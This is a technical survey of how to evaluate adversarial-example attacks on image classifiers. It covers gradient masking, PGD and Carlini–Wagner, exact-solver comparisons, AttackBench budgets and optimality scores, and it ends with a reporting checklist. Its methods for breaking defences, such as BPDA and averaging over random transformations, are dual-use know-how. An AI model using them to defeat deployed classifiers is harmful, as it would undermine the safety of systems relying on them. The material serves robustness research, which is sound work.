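Untargeted attacks often maximize the cross-entropy for the true class. When the true class leads by 14 logits, the gradient of that loss is tiny but still representable in single precision. Carlini and Wagner found gradients of this size on undefended networks too. PGD can still follow such a gradient because it uses only the sign, but in a penalty attack the distance term easily overwhelms the gradient.

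At a lead of 200, the slope rounds to zero and PGD stops too, because single precision cannot store positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Double precision can store the slope, so PGD can follow its sign again.

The target's cross-entropy should work at either lead because its slope is close to 1. If a targeted attack such as L-BFGS still gets a zero gradient, the code is probably computing the loss from rounded softmax outputs instead of logits.

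To find the cause, an evaluator can recompute a few gradients in double precision and then with the logits divided by 100. If zeros turn into usable values, rounding was at least part of the problem. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes an automatic check that flags any image whose gradient has zero length or produces an error. This check would catch gradients rounded to zero on a distilled network but would miss a nonzero slope as small as 0.0000008.

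### Success at an unlimited radius

The simplest test of an attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation. With pixels between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 1 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, including one that the classifier assigns to a different class. An adversarial example therefore exists for every image, so a working attack should always find one.

At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier can give that grey image only one label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, true accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 10%. If accuracy under PGD is 30%, PGD has missed adversarial examples for at least 20% of the images.

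*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five warning signs of gradient masking, including an attack that fails at an unlimited radius and a success rate that does not rise when the radius grows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the robustness curve until the attack succeeds on every image. Pintor and colleagues run the unlimited attack on a small random sample and report a problem if it fails on even one image. They attribute such failures to flat regions or poor local minima and suggest changing the loss.

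Minimum-norm attacks have no radius limit to remove, so their ordinary success rate serves as the test. L-BFGS failed this test on ImageNet in Carlini and Wagner's early comparison, and the Carlini–Wagner attack failed it on the provably trained MNIST network in the ALMA paper. Averaging the distance over only the successful attacks would hide both failures.

Passing this test is little evidence that the distances are small. An attack that replaced each image with a photograph of another class would succeed every time, but the distances would be large.

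### Running for long enough and keeping the best result

The 2019 guidelines suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. For a minimum-norm attack, the distances should similarly stop falling. Two of the defence evaluations that Pintor and colleagues criticise used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

Pintor and colleagues measure convergence from a single run. At each step, they record the lowest loss found so far. They then divide the improvement over the last 10 steps by the total improvement. If the result is 1% or more, the attack was still making progress. For example, if the best loss fell from 3.00 to 0.50 over 100 steps and stood at 0.53 after step 90, the last 10 steps contributed 0.03/2.50, or 1.2%, of the total improvement, so the run was too short.

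For a minimum-norm attack, it makes more sense to apply the same calculation to the length of the shortest successful perturbation than to the loss. These attacks are designed to stay near the class boundary, where the loss hardly changes even while the perturbation is still getting shorter.

An attack can also converge to a poor answer, as Carlini–Wagner seems to have done on ImageNet in the ALMA paper. An attack with zero gradients also looks converged, because its loss never changes.

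A successful attack can be recorded as a failure if the code returns the wrong image. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image, even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier and the last did not. They detect this by checking whether any step succeeded, and fix it with a wrapper that keeps the best image. For distance measurements, the wrapper should keep the smallest successful perturbation, not the one with the lowest loss.

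AutoAttack had a related problem. When it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image. This matters when the evaluator makes examples on one model to use on another, because AutoAttack would have discarded an image that narrowly failed to fool the first model but might have fooled the second. It doesn't matter when the evaluator attacks the model directly.

### Changing the loss and the starting point

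Croce and Hein's tests of Auto-PGD showed that different losses fail on different networks, so it is worth running an attack with at least two, such as cross-entropy and the margin loss.

The 2019 guidelines also recommend random starts, several step sizes, and both targeted and untargeted attacks. Another check is to compare an iterative attack with a one-step attack. According to Athalye and colleagues, the iterative attack should always do better, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck in a local minimum.

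Results should be compared image by image, because an attack that breaks fewer images overall can still break some that another attack misses. Suppose one attack breaks 50 images out of 100 and another breaks 30, including 10 that the first missed. Together they break 60, so true accuracy under attack is at most 40%, not 50%. The guidelines recommend taking the strongest result for each image before averaging, which for a minimum-norm attack means keeping the smallest perturbation.

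### Adding attacks that do not need the gradient

Changing the loss or starting point may not overcome gradient masking if all the attacks use the same broken gradient. The guidelines therefore recommend adding at least one attack that uses only the model's scores and one that uses only its labels. Both should succeed less often than a white-box attack, which has more information. If either does better, the white-box attack needs repair. In the AutoAttack study, Square Attack, which uses only scores, outperformed the white-box attacks on one defence.

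Random noise is an even simpler check. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points within the radius, and the guidelines suggest at least 10,000 per image. If any of these points fools the classifier where the gradient attack did not, the gradient attack has failed. Passing this test is weak evidence, however, because random noise is much less effective than an attack and will probably miss a small adversarial region.

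Transfer is a stronger test. The evaluator trains a similar network without the defence, makes adversarial examples that this network misclassifies with high confidence, and tries them on the defended network. This would have revealed the weakness of defensive distillation without any gradients from the distilled network, since Carlini and Wagner's high-confidence examples transferred to it. High confidence requires larger perturbations, so the test can show that a defence has not removed adversarial examples, but not how close the nearest one is.

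### Adapting the attack to the defence

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks reduced the accuracy of six of those to between 0% and 9%, and of the seventh to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

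Some of the seven defences contained a step with no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round each pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues keep the rounding in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they treat it as if it left the pixels unchanged. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is inexact, so the attack may need more steps.

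The rounding has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack was many times weaker on one defence and did not work on another. Removing the rounding from both passes would mean attacking the undefended network and hoping that the resulting image still worked with rounding restored. Pintor and colleagues detect this problem by checking for images that fool the simplified model but not the real one.

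Other defences add randomness, for example by shifting or resizing the image by a random amount on each pass. A gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over Transformation addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws. With 30 draws, each step takes 60 queries, so a budget of 2,000 allows only 33 steps.

Pintor and colleagues test for unstable gradients by measuring the loss at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the image. If the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average, they recommend averaging before running the attack.

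When a defence cleans an image through many rounds of optimisation, differentiating through all the rounds can make the gradient explode or vanish. Athalye and colleagues instead search over a new variable z and build the image as h(z), choosing h so that cleaning leaves h(z) unchanged. The attack then differentiates h instead of the cleaning process. It still has to compare h(z) with the original image to measure the perturbation.

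These repairs apply to both families of attacks. Athalye and colleagues used PGD for ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner formulation for ℓ2, with 100 to 10,000 steps. They considered using an iterative attack much more important than which optimiser it used.

There is no general recipe for adapting an attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen published defences. The researchers read each defence's paper for reasons it might fail, studied the code, and then designed an attack to test those ideas. They caution that some versions of a technique may still improve robustness even if its evaluation was flawed. According to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen defences appeared after the 2019 guidelines, and their robustness was still overstated.

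### Passing every check is not proof

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their five warning signs might not cover every case, but some researchers have treated them as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, particularly for defences that inject random noise, because the signs do not cover every form of gradient obfuscation.

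The 2019 guidelines similarly warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that some of the strongest known defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not meet every item. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes indicators of this kind as passive, because they check for signs of failure in a run whose correct answer is unknown. A more active test is to run the attack on a problem with a known answer. The guidelines suggest trying a new attack on defences that other researchers have already broken, or on a model deliberately built to be vulnerable. If the attack fails on these, its results on an unfamiliar defence are unreliable.

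These tests show whether an attack can find adversarial examples at all. To measure how far its perturbations are from the smallest possible, an evaluator needs a network small enough to compute the smallest perturbation exactly.

### How exact solvers find the minimum

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off. An exact solver searches the on–off patterns, discarding those it can prove irrelevant. In the worst case, the number of patterns doubles with each additional unit. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, so no known method is fast on every network.

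In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a solver that either proves no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. They started from a Carlini–Wagner result and bisected until the largest distance proved to contain no adversarial example was within 0.001 of the smallest distance at which they had found one.

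Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave the problem to a general-purpose optimiser that handles both continuous and yes-or-no variables. They represent a ReLU with input x and output y by four inequalities and a variable a that is either 0 or 1. If the input can range from −1 to 3, these are:

> y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 3a, y ≤ x + (1 − a)

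Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal x, so the inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly. If the solver can prove that x stays positive or stays negative for every allowed image, the unit is always on or always off and needs no yes-or-no variable.

This explains how Tjeng and colleagues could handle a network with 107,496 ReLUs. For an average image, only about 1,900 of them could switch between active and inactive within the chosen radius, and the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of images. Training also affects solving time. On an MNIST network trained to make proofs easier, the solver took 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 136 seconds on a network of the same design trained on PGD examples.

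### How close Carlini–Wagner came

Carlini, Katz and colleagues tested a fully connected MNIST network and an adversarially trained copy. The network had about 20,000 weights, fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy. They attacked 10 images towards each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 90 problems for each network and norm. The table covers only the problems that Reluplex finished. The last column averages the gaps for individual problems, so it differs from the gap between the mean distances.

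| Network | Norm | Problems finished | Carlini–Wagner distance | Exact distance | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six problems are too few to say much about ℓ1 on the ordinary network. The paper also gives averages over all 90 problems, which show smaller gaps of 3% to 11%. These averages probably understate the true gaps, because for unfinished searches the paper uses the closest adversarial example found before time ran out.

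Some individual results were much worse than the averages. In many cases, the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's. Poor results also clustered by image. For one digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter across the targets. For most of these targets, gradient descent had started by moving away from the closest adversarial example and settled in a worse local minimum.

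Random starts did not help much, although an early version of the Carlini–Wagner paper reported a 12% average improvement from multiple starts. Gradient descent did find the known solution when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards it, but an evaluator attacking a larger network does not know which way to move. Evaluators should therefore not rely on restarts alone.

The attack was more reliable for comparing the two networks. On the 35 ℓ∞ problems that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training increased the exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distance found by the attack increased from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated the distance by a similar percentage on each network, so the errors largely cancelled out in the comparison. They would not cancel out if one network masked its gradients.

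Carlini and colleagues did not test the Carlini–Wagner attack in its strongest form. They adapted it to ℓ∞ and ℓ1, so the gaps do not directly measure the ℓ2 attack's accuracy.

### What PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues measured how many adversarial examples PGD missed at a fixed radius. The table shows four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different radius. For all four, the solver determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within the radius. The last column excludes images the network misclassified without an attack.

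| Radius | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The misses are easy to overlook in the overall error rates. At a radius of 0.1, PGD missed one in nine of the images that an attack could break, but this made its error rate only 0.27 percentage points too low.

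PGD missed adversarial examples most often when an image's smallest adversarial perturbation was only slightly shorter than the radius. Tjeng and colleagues suggest this is because PGD succeeds only if its random start lies in a region from which gradient steps lead to an adversarial example. That region is probably small when adversarial examples exist only at distances close to the radius. Their analysis used a single random start, so restarts would probably find some of the missed examples.

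An attack is therefore most likely to miss an existing adversarial example near the end of a bisection search, when the search tests radii just above the true minimum. Extra restarts are most useful at that stage.

Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network whose adversarial examples lie just inside the tested radius. The network would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable.

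On the network with 107,496 ReLUs, PGD found an error rate of 76.52% at a radius of 8/255, while the true rate was between 77.29% and 77.60%. That network misclassified 73% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, so this result is weak evidence about how PGD performs on large, accurate classifiers.

### Several attacks against the exact answer

Marro and Lombardi compared the perturbations found by seven ℓ∞ attacks with exact minima on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used nine networks per dataset, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. For fixed-radius attacks, they searched for the smallest successful radius. The table shows how much larger each attack's perturbations were, on average, than the exact minimum.

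| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 44% | 32% |
| Shortest result from all seven attacks | 4% | 2% |

Neither Carlini–Wagner nor PGD was better on both datasets. DeepFool's lead on CIFAR-10 is surprising because it stops at the first adversarial example it finds. Its linear approximation may work well for networks this small, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

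Using several attacks helped more than choosing the best single one, because their errors differed from image to image. Removing Carlini–Wagner from the CIFAR-10 pool raised the average excess from 2.2% to 3.8%, even though DeepFool had done better on its own.

The study also includes an example of a badly tuned attack. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the original. With 200 steps and a learning rate of 0.001, its CIFAR-10 perturbations were 51% too long on average. With 5,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.00001, which Marro and Lombardi chose as the stronger setting, they were 509% too long. The attack still succeeded on every image, so checking its success rate would not have revealed the problem.

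Marro and Lombardi found that the pool's distances were almost linearly related to the exact ones, with an average R² above 0.99, and they suggest using this relationship to correct the pool's overestimates. The correction could work for networks similar to the ones they tested, but they warn that their results may not carry over to other data or defences, so they don't justify subtracting 4% from a distance measured on a large ImageNet classifier.

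Their averages also leave out images for which the solver could not prove it had found the minimum. These made up 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases on average, and 44% for one ordinary CIFAR-10 network. If the images that are hardest for the solver are also hardest for the attacks, the true gaps are larger.

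## Setting equal budgets and measuring attack strength

Exact solvers can measure an attack's error only on small networks, so evaluators have to compare attacks with each other on larger ones. The outcome depends on how much computation each attack gets and how the evaluator summarises the distances.

### Counting passes instead of steps

A plain gradient step takes two queries, one forward pass and one backward pass, but many attacks need more. DeepFool and JSMA compute a separate gradient for each class, and Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues say in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that this extra computation is largely overlooked. Inefficient code can also add passes. Cinà and colleagues found code that computes the gradients of the margin loss's two logits separately, although one backward pass through their difference is enough.

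The query count should cover everything an attack repeats, including restarts, target classes, line-search trials, and every value of c or ε. The table compares the maximum number of queries per image for several set-ups from earlier sections with the limit of 2,000 in AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues.

| Set-up | Calculation | Queries | Multiple of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner loss study, one target | 20 values of c × 10,000 steps × 2 | 400,000 | 200 |
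| The same for all nine wrong labels | 9 × 400,000 | 3,600,000 | 1,800 |
| Carlini's published code, one target | 9 values of c × 10,000 steps × 2 | 180,000 | 90 |
| L-BFGS with Tabacof and Valle's search, one target | 21 values of C × 150 iterations × 2 | 6,300, plus rejected trials | 3 |
| PGD with 20 random starts, one radius | 20 starts × 100 steps × 2 | 4,000 | 2 |
| The same at ten radii | 10 × 4,000 | 40,000 | 20 |
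| DDN | 1,000 steps × 2 | 2,000 | 1 |

For L-BFGS, the reported budget should be the number of objective evaluations rather than iterations, because the solver also runs the network on trial steps it rejects.

An attack can use far fewer queries than its maximum. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it finds an error, so it uses the fewest queries on the weakest networks. In the ℓ2 tests in *Adversarial Frontiers*, it used 372 queries per image on a network with 2% accuracy under attack and 7,006 on one with 71%. A comparison should therefore give both the maximum and the measured average.

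Queries are also an imperfect unit of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, counts a backward pass as about twice the work of a forward pass. By that measure, the 5,000 forward passes of Square Attack take as much computation as 1,667 gradient steps, but counting each pass as one query equates them with 2,500 steps. Definitions of a query also vary. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, counts only forward passes, which would halve the query count of a gradient attack. Reporting forward and backward passes separately avoids both problems.

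### How AttackBench enforces the limit

AttackBench allows 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 plain gradient steps. Cinà and colleagues leave each attack's code unchanged and put the network inside a wrapper, which the attack calls as if it were the network. The wrapper does three things:

1. It counts the forward and backward passes for each image.
2. It saves the smallest perturbation that has fooled the network so far.
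3. Once an image reaches the limit, it returns the correct label on every forward pass and a gradient of zero on every backward pass.

The attack can keep running without an error, but it makes no further progress. Each image needs its own count because some images in a batch reach the limit before others.

Some libraries return the last image an attack produces instead of the best one. The benchmark corrects for this by saving the best perturbation the attack finds, so its results may be better than what someone using the same library would get.

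Fixed-radius attacks share the 2,000 queries among the ten runs of their radius search, which starts at 100 for ℓ0 and 10 for ℓ1.

Cinà and colleagues shortened the Carlini–Wagner attack so that its whole search over c fits within the query limit. Carlini's code starts at c = 0.001, a value that usually fails, and can use 20,000 queries before trying another value. A limit of 2,000 would stop it a tenth of the way through that first run.

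If the search tries nine values, each gets only about 111 steps, far fewer than the 1,000 that Carlini and Wagner found were usually enough. AttackBench is a fair test of their attack with 2,000 queries, but it gives little evidence of how the attack would perform with 180,000.

L-BFGS is missing from AttackBench altogether, so the benchmark cannot show how the 2013 attack compares with the others at equal cost.

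### What an equal limit leaves unequal

Some attacks use far fewer passes than the limit allows. The table shows the average number of passes per image for five versions of the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack on AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network.

| Library | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| ART | 475 | 1,524 | 1,999 |
| AdvLib | 999 | 999 | 1,998 |
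| Foolbox | 780 | 780 | 1,560 |
| TorchAttacks | 201 | 201 | 402 |

CleverHans and ART used almost the same number of queries, but ART made less than half as many forward passes, so it tried fewer candidate images. TorchAttacks used only a fifth of its budget. If it finds larger perturbations than the others, this may be because it stopped early, not because of the attack itself.

An attack cut off partway through a long run may also do worse than one set up for a short run. ART's version of EAD reached the limit after 334 forward passes because it made five backward passes for each of them. An attack that shrinks its step size over a planned 1,000 steps would still be taking large steps at that point. *Adversarial Frontiers* records the distance every 10 queries, so one run gives results for many budgets. This is an efficient way to see when an attack stops improving, but an attack set up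 for 200 queries might do better than a longer run does in its first 200.

Cinà and colleagues use each implementation's default settings, apart from the change to Carlini–Wagner. This prevents them from tuning the attacks they favour and reflects what many users will run, but it also means they compare software packages as much as algorithms. Auto-PGD, for example, uses cross-entropy by default in its original code and the DLR loss in AdvLib. An evaluator who wants to compare algorithms has to tune each attack with the same number of trials, on images outside the test set.

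All attacks in AttackBench are untargeted in the sense that any wrong label counts. Targeted Auto-PGD tries several target classes and keeps the best result. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to reach a chosen label, but AttackBench does not test how well it does that. Their method for finding the easiest label runs a full search for each wrong class, which would leave 222 queries per class on CIFAR-10, or 12 steps for each of nine values of c.

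Attacks that use similar numbers of queries can have very different run times. On one CIFAR-10 network, ART's ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner attack took about 1,390 seconds for 1,913 queries per image, while AdvLib's PGD took 37 seconds for 1,990. Much of this kind of difference comes from batching. In AttackBench's main ℓ∞ results for CIFAR-10, which use batches of 128 images, Auto-PGD took 712 seconds and PGD took 282. With one image at a time, both took 10.0 seconds. Batching probably has this effect because most fixed-radius code accepts only one radius per batch.

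Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact run times because they had batched only their ℓ2 attack and thought an unfair comparison would be worse than none.

Sheatsley and colleagues include time in the cost of an adversarial example by adding it to the distance:

> cost = ‖δ‖ₚ + θ · time

They built 576 attacks by recombining the parts of known ones in a single framework, so that any speed-up in the code applied to all of them. On MNIST, the ranking of ℓ∞ attacks changed little as θ, the weight given to time relative to distance, rose from 0 to 2. For ℓ0 attacks, the ranking that ignored time was a poor predictor of the rankings that included it. The formula's weakness is that θ has no natural value, so it is usually clearer to report time and distance separately.

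### Success rates, medians and areas

Suppose two attacks run on three images that a network classifies correctly, and find these distances.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Shorter of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The success rate at a radius is the share of images for which the attack found an error at that distance or less. At a radius of 0.25, A succeeds on one image and B on none. At 0.6, B succeeds on all three and A on two. An evaluator could therefore make either attack look stronger by choosing the radius.

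The median distance is the radius at which the attack has succeeded on half of the images. It is 0.4 for B and 0.5 for A, so B is stronger by this measure. The median does not reflect the distances the attack needed on the harder half of the images. Cinà and colleagues also point out that neither the median nor the success rate at one radius shows how close an attack came to the best possible result.

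Another common measure is the distance an attack needs to bring accuracy almost to zero, which depends heavily on the last few images it fools. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked 192 ℓ2 attacks on MNIST by the distance needed to push accuracy below 1%. DeepFool and FAB ranked 136th and 137th, far behind Carlini–Wagner at 69th, because neither pushed accuracy below 1%. Yet their robustness curves fell almost vertically at very small distances, and Sheatsley and colleagues considered them clearly superior.

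The area under the robustness curve uses every radius, and a smaller area means a stronger attack. A's curve is at 100% up to 0.2, at 67% up to 0.5 and at 33% up to 0.9, which gives an area of 0.533. This equals A's mean distance, as it always does when the curve extends to zero accuracy. B's area is 0.433.

Areas from different networks are hard to compare because a more robust or more accurate network gives every attack a larger area. A single complete failure would also make the area infinite.

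### Attack optimality

AttackBench deals with both problems by comparing each attack with the attack frontier, the curve obtained by taking the shortest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. In the example, the frontier's distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. AttackBench measures every area only up to ε₀, the radius at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, which is 0.6 here. Attack optimality is then

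> (a · ε₀ − area for the attack) / (a · ε₀ − area for the frontier)

where a is the clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified images. The product a · ε₀ is the area an attack would leave if it never succeeded within ε₀, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1.

With A's third distance cut off at 0.6, A's area is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.433. B's area is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3, also 0.433, and the frontier's is 0.4. Clean accuracy is 1, so both attacks score (0.6 − 0.433)/(0.6 − 0.4), or 83.3%.

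A simpler calculation gives the same score. An attack's credit on each correctly classified image is ε₀ minus its distance, or zero if its distance is greater than ε₀. The credits are 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 for A, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 for B, and 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 for the frontier, so both attacks get 0.5 out of a possible 0.6.

This version makes it easier to see that an attack can fail on an image without lowering its score. Image 3 sets ε₀, so it adds nothing to any attack's score, and A would still score 83.3% if it had failed there completely. The success rate at an unlimited radius should therefore be reported with the optimality score.

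The formula includes clean accuracy to cancel the effect of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. If we add a fourth image that is already misclassified, its distance is zero. Clean accuracy falls to 0.75, A's area to 0.325 and the frontier's to 0.3, but A's score is still (0.45 − 0.325)/(0.45 − 0.3) = 83.3%. Without the correction, it would be 91.7%. The median has no such correction, so adding the fourth image gives both attacks a median of 0.35 and removes B's lead.

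The score also depends on which other attacks are in the pool, so adding a third attack can change the order of two others. If attack C finds an error at 0.45 on image 3 and does no better than A and B on the other images, ε₀ drops to 0.45. A's score stays at 83.3%, but B's falls to 66.7%. On image 2, A's credit drops from 0.1 to zero and B's from 0.2 to 0.05, which halves B's lead there, while A's lead on image 1 stays at 0.1.

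A single very robust image can have the opposite effect and make every attack look nearly perfect. If we add a fourth image on which both attacks find a distance of 10, ε₀ becomes 10. A's score rises to 98.6% and B's to 99.7%, although neither attack has improved on the first three images. Small differences between scores near 100% may therefore hide larger relative differences in distance on typical images.

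AttackBench ranks attacks overall by averaging each attack's score over several networks. This average can hide a serious failure. An attack that scores 95% on four networks and 5% on a fifth averages 77%, the same as an attack that scores 77% on all five.

A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better, not that the attack found the smallest possible perturbations. When Marro and Lombardi checked a pool of seven attacks against exact solutions, they still found a gap between the pool's best perturbations and the smallest ones.

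Sheatsley and colleagues also measure the area between an attack's curve and a pooled best, but their pooled curve takes the lowest accuracy that any single attack achieved at each radius. If one attack finds distances of 0.2 and 0.9 on two images and another finds 0.9 and 0.2, accuracy under each attack is 50% between those distances, and so is the pooled accuracy. AttackBench's frontier uses the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, so its accuracy falls to zero at 0.2. The frontier is the better reference for measuring the smallest perturbation, because an evaluator can keep the best result for each image.

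The sources use different names for these measures. The extended version of AttackBench calls the area AUSEC, the published version calls it AUREC, and *Adversarial Frontiers* calls attack optimality the Attack Optimality Index.

### A checklist for reporting a comparison

- Name the networks and their clean accuracy. Identify the exact images, as AttackBench does with a hash of each one, and state whether they include images the network already misclassifies.
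- State the norm, the pixel range and whether the distances are for images rounded to 256 levels.
- State whether any wrong label counts. If the attack aims at chosen labels, explain how you chose them and whether you report the easiest, the average or the hardest.
- Give the library, its version, the loss and every setting that differs from the default.
- List the steps, restarts, target classes, and values of c or ε, so that a reader can work out the maximum number of queries.
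- Report the measured forward and backward passes separately, and explain what happens when an attack reaches the limit.
- Report how many settings you tried for each attack and which images you used for tuning.
- State whether the distances come from the best perturbation at any step or from the image that the attack returned.
- Give the success rate at an unlimited radius, and explain how failures enter the mean or median.
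- Show the whole robustness curve at two or more query limits, for example 2,000 and 20,000, and publish the distance for each image if possible.
- With any optimality score, list the attacks in the pool, the value of ε₀ and the score on each network.
- Report run time separately, with the hardware and batch size.

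## How the attacks rank at equal cost

AttackBench is the broadest comparison of attacks under the same query limit. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 queries per image. They attacked five networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set and four on 5,000 ImageNet images.

### The leaders for each norm

The table lists the five best attacks for each norm and their optimality, averaged over the networks. BIM is the basic iterative method, VFGA is a fast ℓ0 attack that stops early, and PGD-ℓ0 is a version of PGD for sparse perturbations.

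| Norm | Dataset | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | CIFAR-10 | σ-zero 98.4% | FMN 85.3% | VFGA 80.2% | PGD-ℓ0 66.7% | PDPGD 39.3% |
| ℓ0 | ImageNet | σ-zero 99.8% | FMN 87.5% | VFGA 71.2% | PDPGD 53.6% | PGD-ℓ0 39.2% |
| ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | PDPGD 93.2% | Auto-PGD 90.9% | FMN 90.4% | Targeted Auto-PGD 85.4% | EAD 70.0% |
| ℓ1 | ImageNet | Auto-PGD 98.0% | PDPGD 97.3% | Targeted Auto-PGD 94.8% | ALMA 92.5% | EAD 90.7% |
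| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | DDN 92.9% | Auto-PGD 92.9% | Targeted Auto-PGD 92.2% | PDGD 91.7% | FMN 90.8% |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | DDN 98.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD 98.1% | BIM 97.3% | FMN 97.1% | Auto-PGD 95.9% |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6% | Auto-PGD 97.5% | BIM 94.6% | PGD 93.2% | PDPGD 90.8% |
| ℓ∞ | ImageNet | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2% | PDPGD 98.2% | FMN 98.2% | BIM 98.0% | Auto-PGD 97.0% |

For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN, a minimum-norm attack, ties with Auto-PGD, a fixed-radius attack run at ten radii. So at this budget, how well an attack solves its optimization problem matters more than whether it minimizes the norm or fixes the radius.

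The Carlini–Wagner attack isn't in the table. The most similar attack there is EAD, which keeps the margin loss and the search over c. On ImageNet, EAD scored 90.7% with only 609 queries per image and took 78 seconds, while Auto-PGD scored 98.0% and took 1,086 seconds.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) ranks σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as consistently better than the other attacks. This overstates PDPGD's consistency, since it did well for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ but had the lowest ℓ0 score of any attack on CIFAR-10.

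Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use only its sign, so the length of the step doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. The attacks ranked first also shrink their steps during the run. Cinà and colleagues think these features help make an attack good, which is plausible, but they did not test this by removing one feature at a time.

### Carlini–Wagner and PGD are about level for ℓ2

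Cinà and colleagues give a score for every implementation on each CIFAR-10 network, but they publish averages only for the best and worst attacks. The last column of the next table shows the average of the five scores in each row, calculated for this report. The averages for DDN and Auto-PGD both match the published 92.9%.

The five networks are:

- **Undefended:** an ordinary network.
- **Certified:** a network trained so that its robustness can be proved.
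- **Calibrated:** a network trained with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which aims to resist unfamiliar attacks.
- **Masked:** the defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the classifier's output discontinuous.
- **Adversarially trained:** a strong recent network trained on attacks and extra data.

| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | Masked | Adversarially trained | Average |
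|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0% | 88.7% | 97.9% | 83.2% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| Auto-PGD, original code | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| BIM, Foolbox | 97.4% | 71.5% | 95.0% | 82.2% | 95.3% | 88.3% |
| PGD, Torchattacks | 93.9% | 68.9% | 77.1% | 80.3% | 94.9% | 83.0% |
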